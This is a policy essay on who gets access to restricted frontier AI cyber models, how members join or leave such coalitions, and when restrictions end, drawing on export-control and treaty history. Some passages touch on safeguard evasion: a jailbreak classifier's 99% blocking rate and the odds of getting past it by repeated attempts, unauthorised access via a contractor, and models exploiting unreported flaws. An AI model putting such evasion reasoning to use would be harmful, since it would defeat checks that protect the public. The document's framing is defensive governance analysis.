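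The historical evidence is mixed. Gilligan (2004) notes that some major organisations were open to many states from the start. The International Monetary Fund began in 1946 with 39 members. Much of the later growth of the GATT, the post-war trade agreement, came from former colonies of existing members, which could join easily. Gilligan also shows that the trade-off between wide membership and deep cooperation depends on the condition that every member must follow the same policy.

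In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff*, Bearce and Eldredge studied the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, using data on trade between pairs of countries. They argue that both did less to promote trade between members as they added members. But later members differed from the founders, so growth itself may not explain all of the decline.

Different terms for different members can ease the problem. *The Role of Membership Rules in Regional Organizations* describes a "convoy" model, in which almost any state in a region can join, and notes that organisations can still set different rules for different areas of cooperation. An AI coalition could let many organisations share reports of jailbreaks while giving only a few access to the least restricted model.

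### Making membership worth having

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) starts from the problem of free-riding. A country benefits from other countries' emission cuts whether or not it makes any itself, so it has little reason to join an expensive agreement.

A small calculation shows how this limits a coalition. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each unit of cuts by any of them is worth 1 to every country. Cutting x units costs a country x²/2. Acting alone, each country cuts 1 unit. In a coalition of m countries that maximises its members' joint benefit, each member cuts m units. If one leaves, it returns to cutting 1 unit and the remaining members reduce their cuts to m − 1 units each. The country that leaves saves (m² − 1)/2 in costs and loses 2(m − 1) in benefits.

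| Countries in the coalition | Saved by leaving | Lost by leaving | What a member does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Stays |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Is indifferent |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 | Leaves |
| 10 | 49.5 | 18 | Leaves |

This matches Nordhaus's result that, with identical countries and no penalties, only coalitions of two or three are stable. To keep all ten together, a country would have to lose another 31.5 by leaving. Nordhaus proposes a uniform tariff on imports from countries outside the club, and calculates that a fairly low tariff would attract many members as long as the agreed carbon price was no more than $50 per ton.

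In the model, countries pursue their national economic interest, unaffected by ideology or short-sighted politics. A successful club needs a benefit members can share, dues worth paying, a cheap way to exclude or penalise outsiders, and stable membership.

Hosted access to AI meets the exclusion condition very well, because a developer can easily refuse a customer. But the benefit of access shrinks as public models catch up. Outsiders also gain from some of the members' work, because a patch to open-source software protects everyone who installs it.

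A more serious weakness is that exclusion puts the least pressure on the companies whose cooperation matters most. Being denied access may hurt a hospital a great deal, but it does little harm to a rival developer with a strong model of its own, and that developer can make the restriction useless by releasing its model's weights. To attract such developers, a club would have to offer something else they need, such as chips or access to large markets.

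### India and the four export-control groups

India applied to four export-control groups, all of which admit members by consensus. Their criteria overlap. Broadly, an applicant should make or export the goods in question, enforce effective export controls and support efforts against the spread of weapons.

| Group | What it controls | Result of India's application | Is China a member? |
|---|---|---|---|
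| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, large drones and their parts | Joined in June 2016 | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional weapons and dual-use goods | Joined in December 2017 | No |
| Australia Group | Materials for chemical and biological weapons | Joined in January 2018 | No |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear materials and technology | Applied in May 2016 and blocked | Yes, since 2004 |

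India had prepared for years. In 2005 it agreed to follow the missile and nuclear groups' guidelines without being a member of either, and in 2010 the United States announced its support for all four memberships. The missile group and the Australia Group have since adopted the term "adherent" for a country that takes this kind of early step, following the guidelines without having a vote. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has observers, including the European Commission, but observer status does not guarantee later membership.

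India's export controls were much the same in each application. The nuclear group differed from the others because China was a member and because one factor it considers is whether an applicant belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a similar treaty. India has never joined the treaty, which would require it to give up its nuclear weapons. This objection was serious because governments had created the group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test.

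When the members met in Seoul in June 2016, China wanted them to agree on a common rule for all states outside the treaty before considering any one applicant. China was the most prominent opponent, but several others also had doubts. Pakistan, a close partner of China and also outside the treaty, had applied a few days after India. If India joined first, it could veto Pakistan's application indefinitely, so China had a reason to insist that both follow the same rule.

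A veto also lets a member block an applicant for reasons unrelated to the applicant's suitability. Italy held up India's entry to the missile group in 2015, reportedly because India was prosecuting two Italian marines over the deaths of two fishermen. India joined about a month after the second marine went home.

A large group that requires consensus will often reject an applicant even if each member rarely objects. If each of the nuclear group's 48 members would accept an applicant with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance of consensus is 0.99^48, or about 62%. At 95%, the chance of consensus falls to 9%, although a two-thirds vote would almost always succeed. Members do not decide independently in practice, but a candidate has no chance if one important member opposes it.

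The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction on nuclear trade in 2008, which gave India many of the practical benefits of membership but no vote in the group. An AI regime can likewise give many organisations access but only a few a say over the rules. Anthropic and the US government chose Glasswing's members, so no partner could veto a competitor.

### Counting the people at risk

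Anthropic has stated one test for partners, which is how many people an attack on their code could harm. In June, it put this figure at more than 100 million for most of its new partners. The test gives a reasonable estimate of b. Because it depends on reach rather than revenue, a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software used in thousands of products could score as highly as a bank.

However, many people are counted under more than one partner. If 76 of the 150 new partners each protect 100 million people, their total is 7.6 billion, close to the world's population. Adding another supplier for people who are already covered may help less than adding the first supplier in a country that has none. The count also doesn't measure how badly each person would suffer. Losing clean water for a week is much worse than losing a photo app.

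The number of people at risk also doesn't show whether a partner will protect its access, so Anthropic has separate security requirements. These matter even for partners that only defend networks, because an intruder who took over a defender's account could use it to attack others. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with the permissions it gives members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders, and the model scored 100% on a benchmark that involves turning known flaws into working attacks. In a test on a newer set of 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

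### The government's unpublished list

Under Executive Order 14409, officials and developers choose trusted partners together, but the Federation of American Scientists found no established criteria for choosing them. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

An applicant that does not know the criteria cannot prepare properly. It may spend money on lobbyists when the money would be better spent on security. If officials reject it, it cannot tell whether it has a weakness to fix. Developers also cannot tell a customer in advance whether the government will approve it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, lists the possible effect on sharing models with foreign governments among the unanswered questions.

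Smaller developers that the White House left out of its August meetings on the framework had even less information. Small security firms may also lose customers to rivals with better tools. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had access to the model as two of Glasswing's first members, while a start-up competing with them had to work without it.

Some secrecy is defensible because a full list of partners would show attackers which accounts to target. But that is a reason to withhold the partners' names, not the criteria for choosing them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that, more broadly, decisions about access are moving out of open politics.

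### Britain waits its turn

AISI wants access in order to test models and warn others about them, so excluding it also deprives other people of information. Leading developers have voluntarily let it do this.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. It could have been an isolated decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only days earlier.

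On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed Politico's report the next day. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and described this as the policy for every new frontier model.

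The American argument resembles the case for Glasswing, that defenders should get a head start. But AISI is a single tester with a long record, so it adds little leak risk, and its tests need not delay any American patches. If each government needs 30 days, testing one after the other also takes 60 days instead of 30, and Anthropic's releases have been only about 75 days apart.

The administration soon reversed the request, The Telegraph reported on 11 October. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The British government gave stronger confirmation the next day, when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before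 release*).

Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Although his statement comes from the government that benefited, it is strong evidence that the reversal happened, but much weaker evidence that Britain will have access to the next model.

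Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights quoted by The Next Web, argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could require it for models sold in Britain. But Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so such a law would have given AISI little leverage in the case that prompted the complaint.

### Published criteria, open applications and an independent body

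The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish function-based criteria for choosing trusted partners. Reviewers would judge applicants by what they do, such as running a power grid or maintaining widely used software, rather than by how well officials know them. This proposal would cost the least of the main ones and could start soonest, but reviewers would still need to judge whether an applicant could protect its access.

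A second option is open application by tier, which both leading developers already use in some form. Applicants for a low tier might need to prove only their identity, while those seeking the fewest refusals would need to show strong security and a clear need. For organisations that evaluate closed models, RUSI (2026) has developed a matrix that matches types of outside access to their risks. The same approach could help with ordinary partners, since a firm that receives only a list of flaws poses less risk than one that can send any prompt.

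An independent body could also decide who gets access, and Anthropic suggested in April that one might eventually run Glasswing. Developers want paying customers, existing members gain from keeping competitors out, and officials may favour companies that cooperate with them, so none of the three is an ideal judge. But a new body would need money, technical staff and access to confidential information, and setting it up would probably take more than one model generation.

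The most persuasive objection to all three proposals is that any test of trust favours established organisations, which have security teams, audit certificates and previous government contracts that a good start-up may lack. Some of this advantage is deserved because large organisations often have better defences, but they also have more people who can make mistakes. If each person with access has a 0.01% chance of causing a leak, a company with 1,000 users has about a 9.5% chance of at least one, compared with 0.1% for a company with ten. The Discord group got in partly through a contractor, so the number of accounts deserves as much attention as the organisation's reputation.

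Several measures would make the test fairer:

- Reviewers could examine the controls an applicant has now and give less weight to its age or earlier contracts.
- A developer could let small firms work inside its own secure environment, so that they would not have to build one.
- New applicants could start in a lower tier and move up after a few months of careful use.
- Organisations that could not qualify could still receive findings through products such as Claude Security.

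Starting in a lower tier is similar to the gradual growth that Downs and colleagues describe, except that a developer can watch how a customer behaves instead of guessing its intentions. This should reduce established organisations' advantage but won't remove it. If a restriction lasts six months and a newcomer spends three of them on probation, the established firms still have a three-month lead.

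### Should admission carry over to the next model?

Developers have usually given existing partners access to a new model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. But access does not always carry over. Techzine reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have access to Mythos 5.1, although it had had access to an earlier Mythos model. The European Commission and ENISA are now preparing their own plan for structured access, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

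Repeating the whole admission process for each model would take a lot of staff time. If vetting takes three working days per partner, 200 partners need 600 days of work. At 4.8 model generations a year, that is 2,880 days, or about 13 full-time reviewers. Vetting each partner once a year would need fewer than three. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need advanced cyber tools. Even annual vetting at this level would be impractical for that many, so most would have to use tiers with lighter, largely automated checks.

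Full carry-over has the opposite problem, because the damage from a leak can rise sharply with one release even though a partner's identity and security change slowly.

The two decisions should therefore be separate. Approval of an organisation could last a year, unless its ownership or security changed significantly. Permission to use a model's most dangerous abilities would depend on tests of that model. On release day, approved partners would get the new model with the public version's safeguards, and reviewers would then decide whether to relax them for each tier. If the review ran late, partners could continue fixing flaws with the previous restricted model on its existing terms.

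## How does a member leave, and when does the restriction end?

An access restriction can stop applying to a member when that member withdraws, when the other members expel it, or when the restriction ends for everyone. If a hospital gives up its access to Mythos 5.2, the restriction continues for everyone else. When Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale, ordinary customers could use the underlying model without anyone leaving Glasswing.

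What happens after a member leaves also depends on who it is. A trusted partner only uses the model, so if it leaves, the group loses one defender. A developer or government may have promised to restrict models under its own control, and once it leaves, it may offer them to anyone.

### Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), lets a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and say what those events are.

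North Korea announced its withdrawal on 12 March 1993, soon after refusing a special inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In June it suspended the withdrawal, according to the IAEA. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* adds that North Korea did this just before the withdrawal would have taken effect, after reaching an agreement with the United States. The notice period had given both sides a deadline to negotiate.

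On 10 January 2003, North Korea again announced its withdrawal, this time with immediate effect. In its statement, published in KCNA's *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), the government repeated the treaty's phrase "supreme interests" and blamed American hostility. North Korea argued that it did not owe a second notice because it had stopped its first on the last day, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT*.

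Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, points to several weaknesses in the rules:

- Each state judges for itself whether events justify leaving, and the treaty has no procedure for deciding whether it acted in good faith.
- The treaty's wording makes the three months a promise rather than a condition of leaving. A state that ignores the notice period may still be out, although others could in theory claim compensation for any harm.
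- North Korea's inspection agreement applied only while it belonged to the treaty, so a valid withdrawal would end the inspections too.

The Security Council could still have imposed sanctions, but any permanent member could have vetoed them.

An AI agreement could avoid two of these problems by specifying that a withdrawal takes effect only when the notice period ends, and that a member's duties to keep logs and answer questions about past conduct continue after it leaves. Leaving should not end an investigation, because a member under investigation has a strong reason to leave.

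### How often states leave treaties

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, 191, or 3.5%, had lost at least one member. Since 1975, a state had left a treaty about once every ten days.

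States had left 14% of the treaties from the first five years after the Second World War, a much larger share than for newer treaties. Older treaties have had more time to lose members, but Helfer suggests that states may also be abandoning outdated agreements. Many withdrawals are routine, as when a foreign ministry drops treaties that no longer matter or replaces an old agreement with a revised one.

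The count leaves out threats to leave, which can matter more than actual departures. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press them to change, and later rejoined both. Iceland left the international whaling convention in 1992, helped set up a rival body with other pro-whaling states, and returned ten years later. A leading AI developer could use similar tactics, because its departure would usually hurt the coalition more than the developer.

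### Why exit is hard to get right

An easy exit makes joining less risky, because a government that doesn't know how an agreement will affect it can join and then leave if it turns out badly. Helfer argues that exit clauses therefore attract more members and may let them make more ambitious promises.

Later, however, members that expect others to leave have less reason to invest in the agreement. Suppose secure facilities cost a member 10 and are worth 3 to it each quarter the agreement lasts. If the agreement has a 10% chance of collapsing at the end of each quarter, it lasts ten quarters on average, and the facilities are worth 30. If the chance is 40%, it lasts two and a half quarters on average, and the facilities are worth 7.5, which is less than they cost, so the member should not build them.

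Leaving can also damage a member's relationships with the others. Schmidt, a political scientist, used data on all treaties registered with the United Nations to argue that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the remaining members ratify fewer agreements with it. This should deter a developer that needs the other members for something else, such as cloud computing or chips, unless it is already on bad terms with them.

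### How much notice?

Anthropic releases about 1.2 model generations every three months, so a partner that gave three months' notice could receive the next model a few weeks later and use it until the notice expired. A departing partner should therefore stop receiving new models on the day it gives notice. Its existing hosted access needs no notice period beyond a few weeks to finish fixing flaws, because the developer can close its account at once.

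A developer or government that leaves needs to give notice so that the other members can respond. If it gives N months' notice and the others need T months to change their own rules, the others are exposed for T − N months. One month's notice is enough for developers that can change their access tiers in that time, but it would leave a group of governments that needs six months exposed for five. However, six months' notice covers more than two model generations, and few developers would agree to it.

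A compromise is to make withdrawal apply only to models the developer has not yet released. After a month's notice, the developer's new models would be free of the group's rules, while its existing restricted models would stay under the old terms until those terms ended. A developer could then leave within roughly one release cycle, but it could not lift the restrictions on a dangerous model by resigning.

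Some treaties delay withdrawals for similar reasons. A withdrawal from the Geneva Conventions normally takes effect after a year. If the withdrawing state is at war, the withdrawal takes effect only after peace is made and the people the conventions protect are released. An AI agreement could likewise delay a withdrawal while members are responding to a stolen model or an ongoing attack.

### What a leaver must return or delete

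Under the general law of treaties, a state that withdraws is freed from future obligations but remains responsible for earlier ones. An AI agreement should specify which duties continue after withdrawal, because a former partner will still have what it obtained from the model.

Hosted access is the easiest to revoke. But the partner may have copies of scanning tools, such as those Anthropic offers to trusted security teams on request, and stored answers from the model, which could help train another model. The partner should delete both, though nobody can easily confirm that it has.

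Details of unpatched flaws need different treatment, since deleting them could leave the software unsafe. The departing partner should first report each flaw to whoever maintains the software, then delete any working attack code and keep the details secret until a fix is available. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it published cryptographic hashes of flaws it could not yet disclose. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, which lets someone prove later that they had the document without revealing it now. A departing partner could use hashes to record what it has handed over, but they can't prove that the partner kept no other copy.

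Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic changed Glasswing's rules to let partners share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public under responsible-disclosure norms. This helps more people fix their software, but findings that have been shared can't be confined to the group again when a partner leaves. The partner's staff also remember which methods worked.

Access is hardest to end when a member has the model weights, because the member can delete its copy and sign a statement saying so while another copy still exists. Partners should therefore get hosted access wherever it is good enough for their work.

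### Removing a member

Anthropic can remove a user from its Cyber Verification Program without a vote. According to its approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which a recipient posted online, Anthropic relaxes safeguards for one organisation account and only for the uses described in the application. It monitors the user's activity and reserves the right to revoke or narrow the relaxed safeguards if it finds use outside those limits.

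The option to narrow access is useful because a user that strays slightly outside its approved work may need only tighter safeguards. Anthropic could also suspend an account at the first sign of theft and hear the user's explanation afterwards, since restoring hosted access takes little effort.

Removing a developer or government is very different from removing a user, who can no longer misuse the model after losing its account. An expelled developer still has its own model and is no longer bound by its promises. Members should usually suspend its benefits instead, such as its vote and its access to the others' jailbreak reports, while its obligations continue. They also need a rule that stops it from voting on its own case, or it could block the suspension, as Russia can in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

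### CoCom closed before its successor was ready

Members can close one arrangement before agreeing on the next, as happened with CoCom, the Western export-control group of the Cold War. Its 17 members decided on 16 November 1993 to shut it down because controls aimed at the Soviet bloc no longer made sense. Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, adds that members worried about their companies' competitiveness and that many thought the United States had too much control over the group.

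The members hoped to have a successor ready when CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, members did not apply its new lists until 1 November 1996, 31 months later.

Much of the delay was about Russia, which had agreed to sell submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft to Iran. The United States wanted Russia to give up these sales, and in December 1994 it reportedly pressed the others to start without Russia. European governments thought the new group would be ineffective without Russia. The United States accepted Russian participation only in June 1995.

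During the gap between CoCom and Wassenaar, which some called "NoCom", governments kept using CoCom's old lists, but each applied them at its own discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* explains that countries could no longer veto one another's exports. The members never regained that power, because Wassenaar also leaves licensing to each government. Closing CoCom before its replacement was in place probably weakened those who wanted strict controls, because governments that preferred looser ones could tolerate the gap.

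Keeping the old lists was much safer than having no controls at all. But 31 months is about 12 of Anthropic's model generations, so a list of AI models that old would be nearly useless. A coalition should keep its common duties, such as protecting model weights, until a successor's rules are in force. A restriction on one model does not need a successor and can end when the reasons for it no longer apply.

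### When have the reasons gone?

Anthropic restricted Mythos-class models because safeguards were not ready and defenders needed a head start. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic also cited the model's large increase in capabilities. These reasons suggest four possible conditions for ending a restriction.

**Comparable ability is freely available.** This condition needs a precise definition of "available". Axios reported 28 days after the Glasswing launch that OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview. But the provider of a hosted model can still monitor its users, so the match alone was a poor reason to end the restriction.

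By August, the downloadable Kimi K3 had finished AISI's range The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview in April. These samples are too small to show whether Kimi K3 is weaker. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. If Kimi K3 had succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts, testers could be fairly confident that it was weaker, because a model with a 30% success rate would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

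The restriction could end when safeguards pass agreed tests. This is closest to the condition Anthropic used. It planned to try its new safeguards first on a less risky Opus model, and it later released Fable 5 while keeping Mythos 5 for selected partners. The condition can therefore justify giving everyone access to the protected version of a model, but not to the version with fewer safeguards or to the weights.

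The test should measure how much effort an attacker needs, because a high blocking rate can be misleading. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But repeated attempts may alert the developer, and Anthropic reported that an answer that gets through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

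The restriction could end when **defenders finish patching**. This fits the aim of giving defenders a head start, but the work may never finish. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. If they could fix 2,000 a month while models found another 1,500, clearing the backlog would take 20 months. If models found 2,000 a month, the backlog would never shrink. A better condition would cover a fixed set of flaws. For example, the restriction could end once users had installed patches for 90% of the most serious flaws found in the first two months. Partners who benefit from the restriction should not be the only ones reporting progress.

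**The restriction can end on a set date.** A date is easy to check but doesn't measure any of the dangers, so it works best as a fallback when the other conditions are unclear.

| Condition | When Mythos-class models would have met it |
|---|---|
| A rival sells comparable hosted access | 5 May 2026 |
| Anyone can download a comparable model | Not clearly by August |
| Safeguards are good enough for general release | 9 June in Anthropic's judgement, 30 June in the government's |
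| Defenders finish patching | Not by June, and perhaps never without a fixed list of flaws |
| Six months pass | 7 October |

If members must meet every condition before lifting the restriction, slow patching could keep the model restricted indefinitely, but if any one condition is enough, a rival's release could end the restriction before the safeguards are ready. General hosted access should open once the model passes the safeguard tests or an equally capable model can be downloaded. Slow patching would be a reason to keep helping defenders, but it wouldn't justify restricting everyone else's access.

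Someone also has to decide whether the safeguards have passed. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an earlier proposal for developers to pause dangerous work together, would let them resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. Anthropic will judge for itself when its current pause on general releases can end. Ortutay reports that Amodei wants the law to require testing by government agencies or organisations they license. These testers would be more credible judges of when to end a restriction than a developer waiting to sell the model.

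### How the June suspension ended

The government ended its June ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without publishing any conditions. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, an article for the technology-policy think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado describes the outcome as a settlement negotiated through private letters. It set no public standard for imposing or lifting a ban.

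The new classifier was clearly part of the settlement, but another developer cannot tell whether a 99% blocking rate would be enough next time, or whether officials would also require a promise of early access and computing power. Public accounts also conflict. White House adviser David Sacks reportedly said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, while Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that produced a harmful result.

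Customers had even less warning. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Maldonado expects careful buyers to spread their work across several suppliers, and some to hesitate before using American models in critical operations. Foreign customers might turn to Chinese open-weight models because American officials can't switch them off.

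Maldonado would handle a reported jailbreak more like an ordinary software flaw. The government would tell the developer in confidence, set a deadline for a fix, and escalate only if the fix failed. The developer would receive written notice and could appeal. Before restricting a closed model, officials would have to show that open-weight or foreign models did not already offer the same ability.

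Maldonado also argues that the return of Mythos 5 to selected organisations proves that narrower options existed. This is partly right, because officials could have limited access by organisation from the start. But by 26 June they had two weeks of evidence that they lacked on 12 June, and an emergency rule has to work before such evidence exists.

### Remedies between inaction and shutdown

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes such a rule. Congress would create an independent agency to review AI security and give it a choice of remedies according to the danger:

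1. For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would fix the problem and monitor use.
2. If a model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the agency could require narrower access and more detailed logs.
3. If users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk ability, the agency could impose temporary restrictions until the developer fixed them.
4. An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

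For a credible and acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim before issuing a temporary order. Independent experts would then validate the finding, and the agency would publish a written decision within 30 days. The government would have to prove its case, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

These deadlines would have helped mainly at the start of the June ban. If the agency had agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was narrow, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online while the company fixed it. The ban lasted only 18 days, so the deadlines might not have ended it sooner.

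One objection is that officials need discretion in an emergency. They may have to act on secret intelligence or against a threat that fits none of the four categories. Even a 72-hour review can be too long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to break into AISI's hardest simulated network was 15.4 hours, so one copy could complete four such attacks in a row in that time, and an attacker could run many copies at once.

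Rasser answers a different version of the objection, that nobody can properly evaluate a model in three days, by saying the agency would only be checking a specific claim against results it already had from testing before release. That seems feasible, but it does not protect anyone during the three days. Officials should also be able to suspend the affected function, or if necessary the whole model, while they check. The suspension should end after 72 hours unless the agency confirms the danger.

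A recent dispute shows why officials' discretion should be limited by orders that lapse automatically, and not only by lawsuits. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that a California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" in August. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that in September a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national-security reasons for a parallel designation under a different law. Judges may defer to officials, and even the successful challenge took about five months, long enough for restricted cyber abilities to spread.

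If restrictions lapse automatically, an overworked agency could miss a deadline and let the restriction on a real threat expire. Rasser would build the new body around CAISI, which has completed more than 40 evaluations but has only about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year. Without funding near that level, officials would have good reason to resist strict deadlines.

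## Can an ad hoc coalition keep up with fast-growing capabilities?

An ad hoc coalition is a group formed at short notice for one task, without a standing organisation or founding treaty. It needs only a few willing members, whereas the kind of agency Rasser proposes would need a law and a steady budget. Project Glasswing began as an ad hoc coalition, and so did older groups that restrict trade in chipmaking equipment and materials for weapons of mass destruction.

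### Quick to form, loosely supervised

Most research on ad hoc coalitions is about military operations. Yf Reykers, John Karlsrud and colleagues wrote in *International Affairs* in 2023 that these coalitions are attractive because governments can set them up quickly, avoid the gridlock of larger organisations, keep control of their own forces and leave easily when the task is done.

T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised the G20 under Brazil's presidency, drew on this research in a 2024 brief. The number of ad hoc coalitions levelled off after the late 2000s, but more countries now take part in them. They do not always form quickly or end soon. When the brief appeared, a Kenyan-led mission to Haiti had UN approval but had not yet deployed. A coalition against the armed group Boko Haram has operated in West Africa since 2015.

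The main weakness is accountability. According to the brief, these coalitions often face looser financial and human-rights rules than UN missions, and their human-rights record is less consistent. They can also take money and attention from standing organisations. GIGA (2022), a German research institute, described the coalitions as short-term crisis tools for like-minded states and concluded that they do not seriously challenge standing organisations. In later work cited in the brief, Brosig and Karlsrud are more worried that governments will get used to bypassing normal procedures.

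The accountability problem has a close parallel in AI, where the White House has never published its framework for reviewing models. The evidence on speed applies less well to AI, because a developer can open or close hosted access without moving troops.

### Short agreements are easier to reach

A coalition can be easier to start if its members don't expect it to last long. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation in two stages, in which states first bargain over an agreement and then have to stop one another from cheating on it. If they expect the agreement to last, the threat of losing future cooperation deters cheating. But each state also has more reason to hold out for a better deal, because it will live with the terms for longer.

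Suppose an agreement would give two members a shared benefit worth 1 a year. Each wants the version that gives it 0.6 rather than 0.4, and each loses 0.1 a year while they have no agreement. Let r be the yearly rate at which they discount the future, including the chance that events make the agreement irrelevant. In Fearon's model, if there is any delay, each member gives in at a rate of r(0.4 + 0.1)/(0.6 − 0.4), or 2.5r. The delay ends when either one gives in, so the combined rate is 5r and the average delay is 1/(5r) years.

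If members expect an agreement to matter for ten years and have no other reason to discount the future, r is 0.1 and the average delay is two years. If they expect it to matter for six months, r is 2 and the average delay is about five weeks.

Some historical cases support this. Governments often agree quickly on short joint tasks, such as intervening in currency markets, while disputes over borders can last for decades. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made their main concessions in May 1967, just before the US government's authority to negotiate expired. However, Fearon had only a rough measure of how long states expected agreements to last, so these comparisons are not a strict test.

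In a larger group, the other members can also threaten to go ahead without a member that holds out. France and Germany did this to Britain when negotiating the Single European Act, which created the EU's single market. The threat would work well on a security firm that wants access to a model, but much less well on the only developer that has the model.

### Promises made before power shifts

Bargaining becomes harder when one side expects to grow much stronger. That side may promise to share its future gains, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it has the advantage. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that its rival may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning, even though both sides would do better under a deal they could trust.

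Let s be the increase in the growing state's chance of winning a war, and c the share of the disputed benefits that a war would destroy. If both states care a lot about the future, the promise fails when s(1 − c) is greater than c. If c is 20%, the promise fails when the chance of winning suddenly rises by more than 25 percentage points. For example, if the growing state's chance will jump from 40% to 70%, its rival attacks first. If the chance rises by 10 points at a time and the states can adjust their deal after each step, no single step is large enough to cause a war this way.

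The prospect of continued dealings doesn't solve this problem. The political scientist Tingley argues that when bargaining strength is about to shift, a higher chance that the sides will keep interacting raises the risk of conflict, because the declining side has more to lose.

For AI, the equivalent of attacking first could be a government banning a foreign model before its own companies fall behind, or a developer rushing out a release before a coalition can restrict it. Frequent renegotiation should help because less changes between deals. But it cannot divide up a single large advance, such as the jump in hacking ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Releasing the most dangerous abilities to a few users at a time can spread out the effect of such a jump, provided the developer has agreed to this beforehand.

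Powell's argument applies best between governments, which have no higher authority to enforce their promises. A developer and a hospital in the same country can sign a contract and enforce it in court.

### Investing when the terms may change

Contracts leave gaps, however, and access agreements for AI have especially large ones because nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, explains the consequences with a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their owners sign a long-term contract that doesn't specify how much ash the coal may contain. Years later, the mine's owners can demand a high price for cleaner coal, because bringing it from elsewhere would be expensive. If the plant's owners foresee this, they may build it between several mines instead, even though transport will cost more.

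A trusted partner that builds its security work around one model faces a similar risk. Suppose the work costs 6 and will be worth 10. If the partner expects the developer to raise its prices later and take half the value, it expects to keep only 5 and should not invest. The two together then miss a gain of 4. The result is the same if the developer never raises its prices but the partner has a 50% chance of losing access before it benefits.

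In 2026, losing access was a more serious risk than rising prices. Prices for Mythos models fell, but the June ban cut off the newest models without warning.

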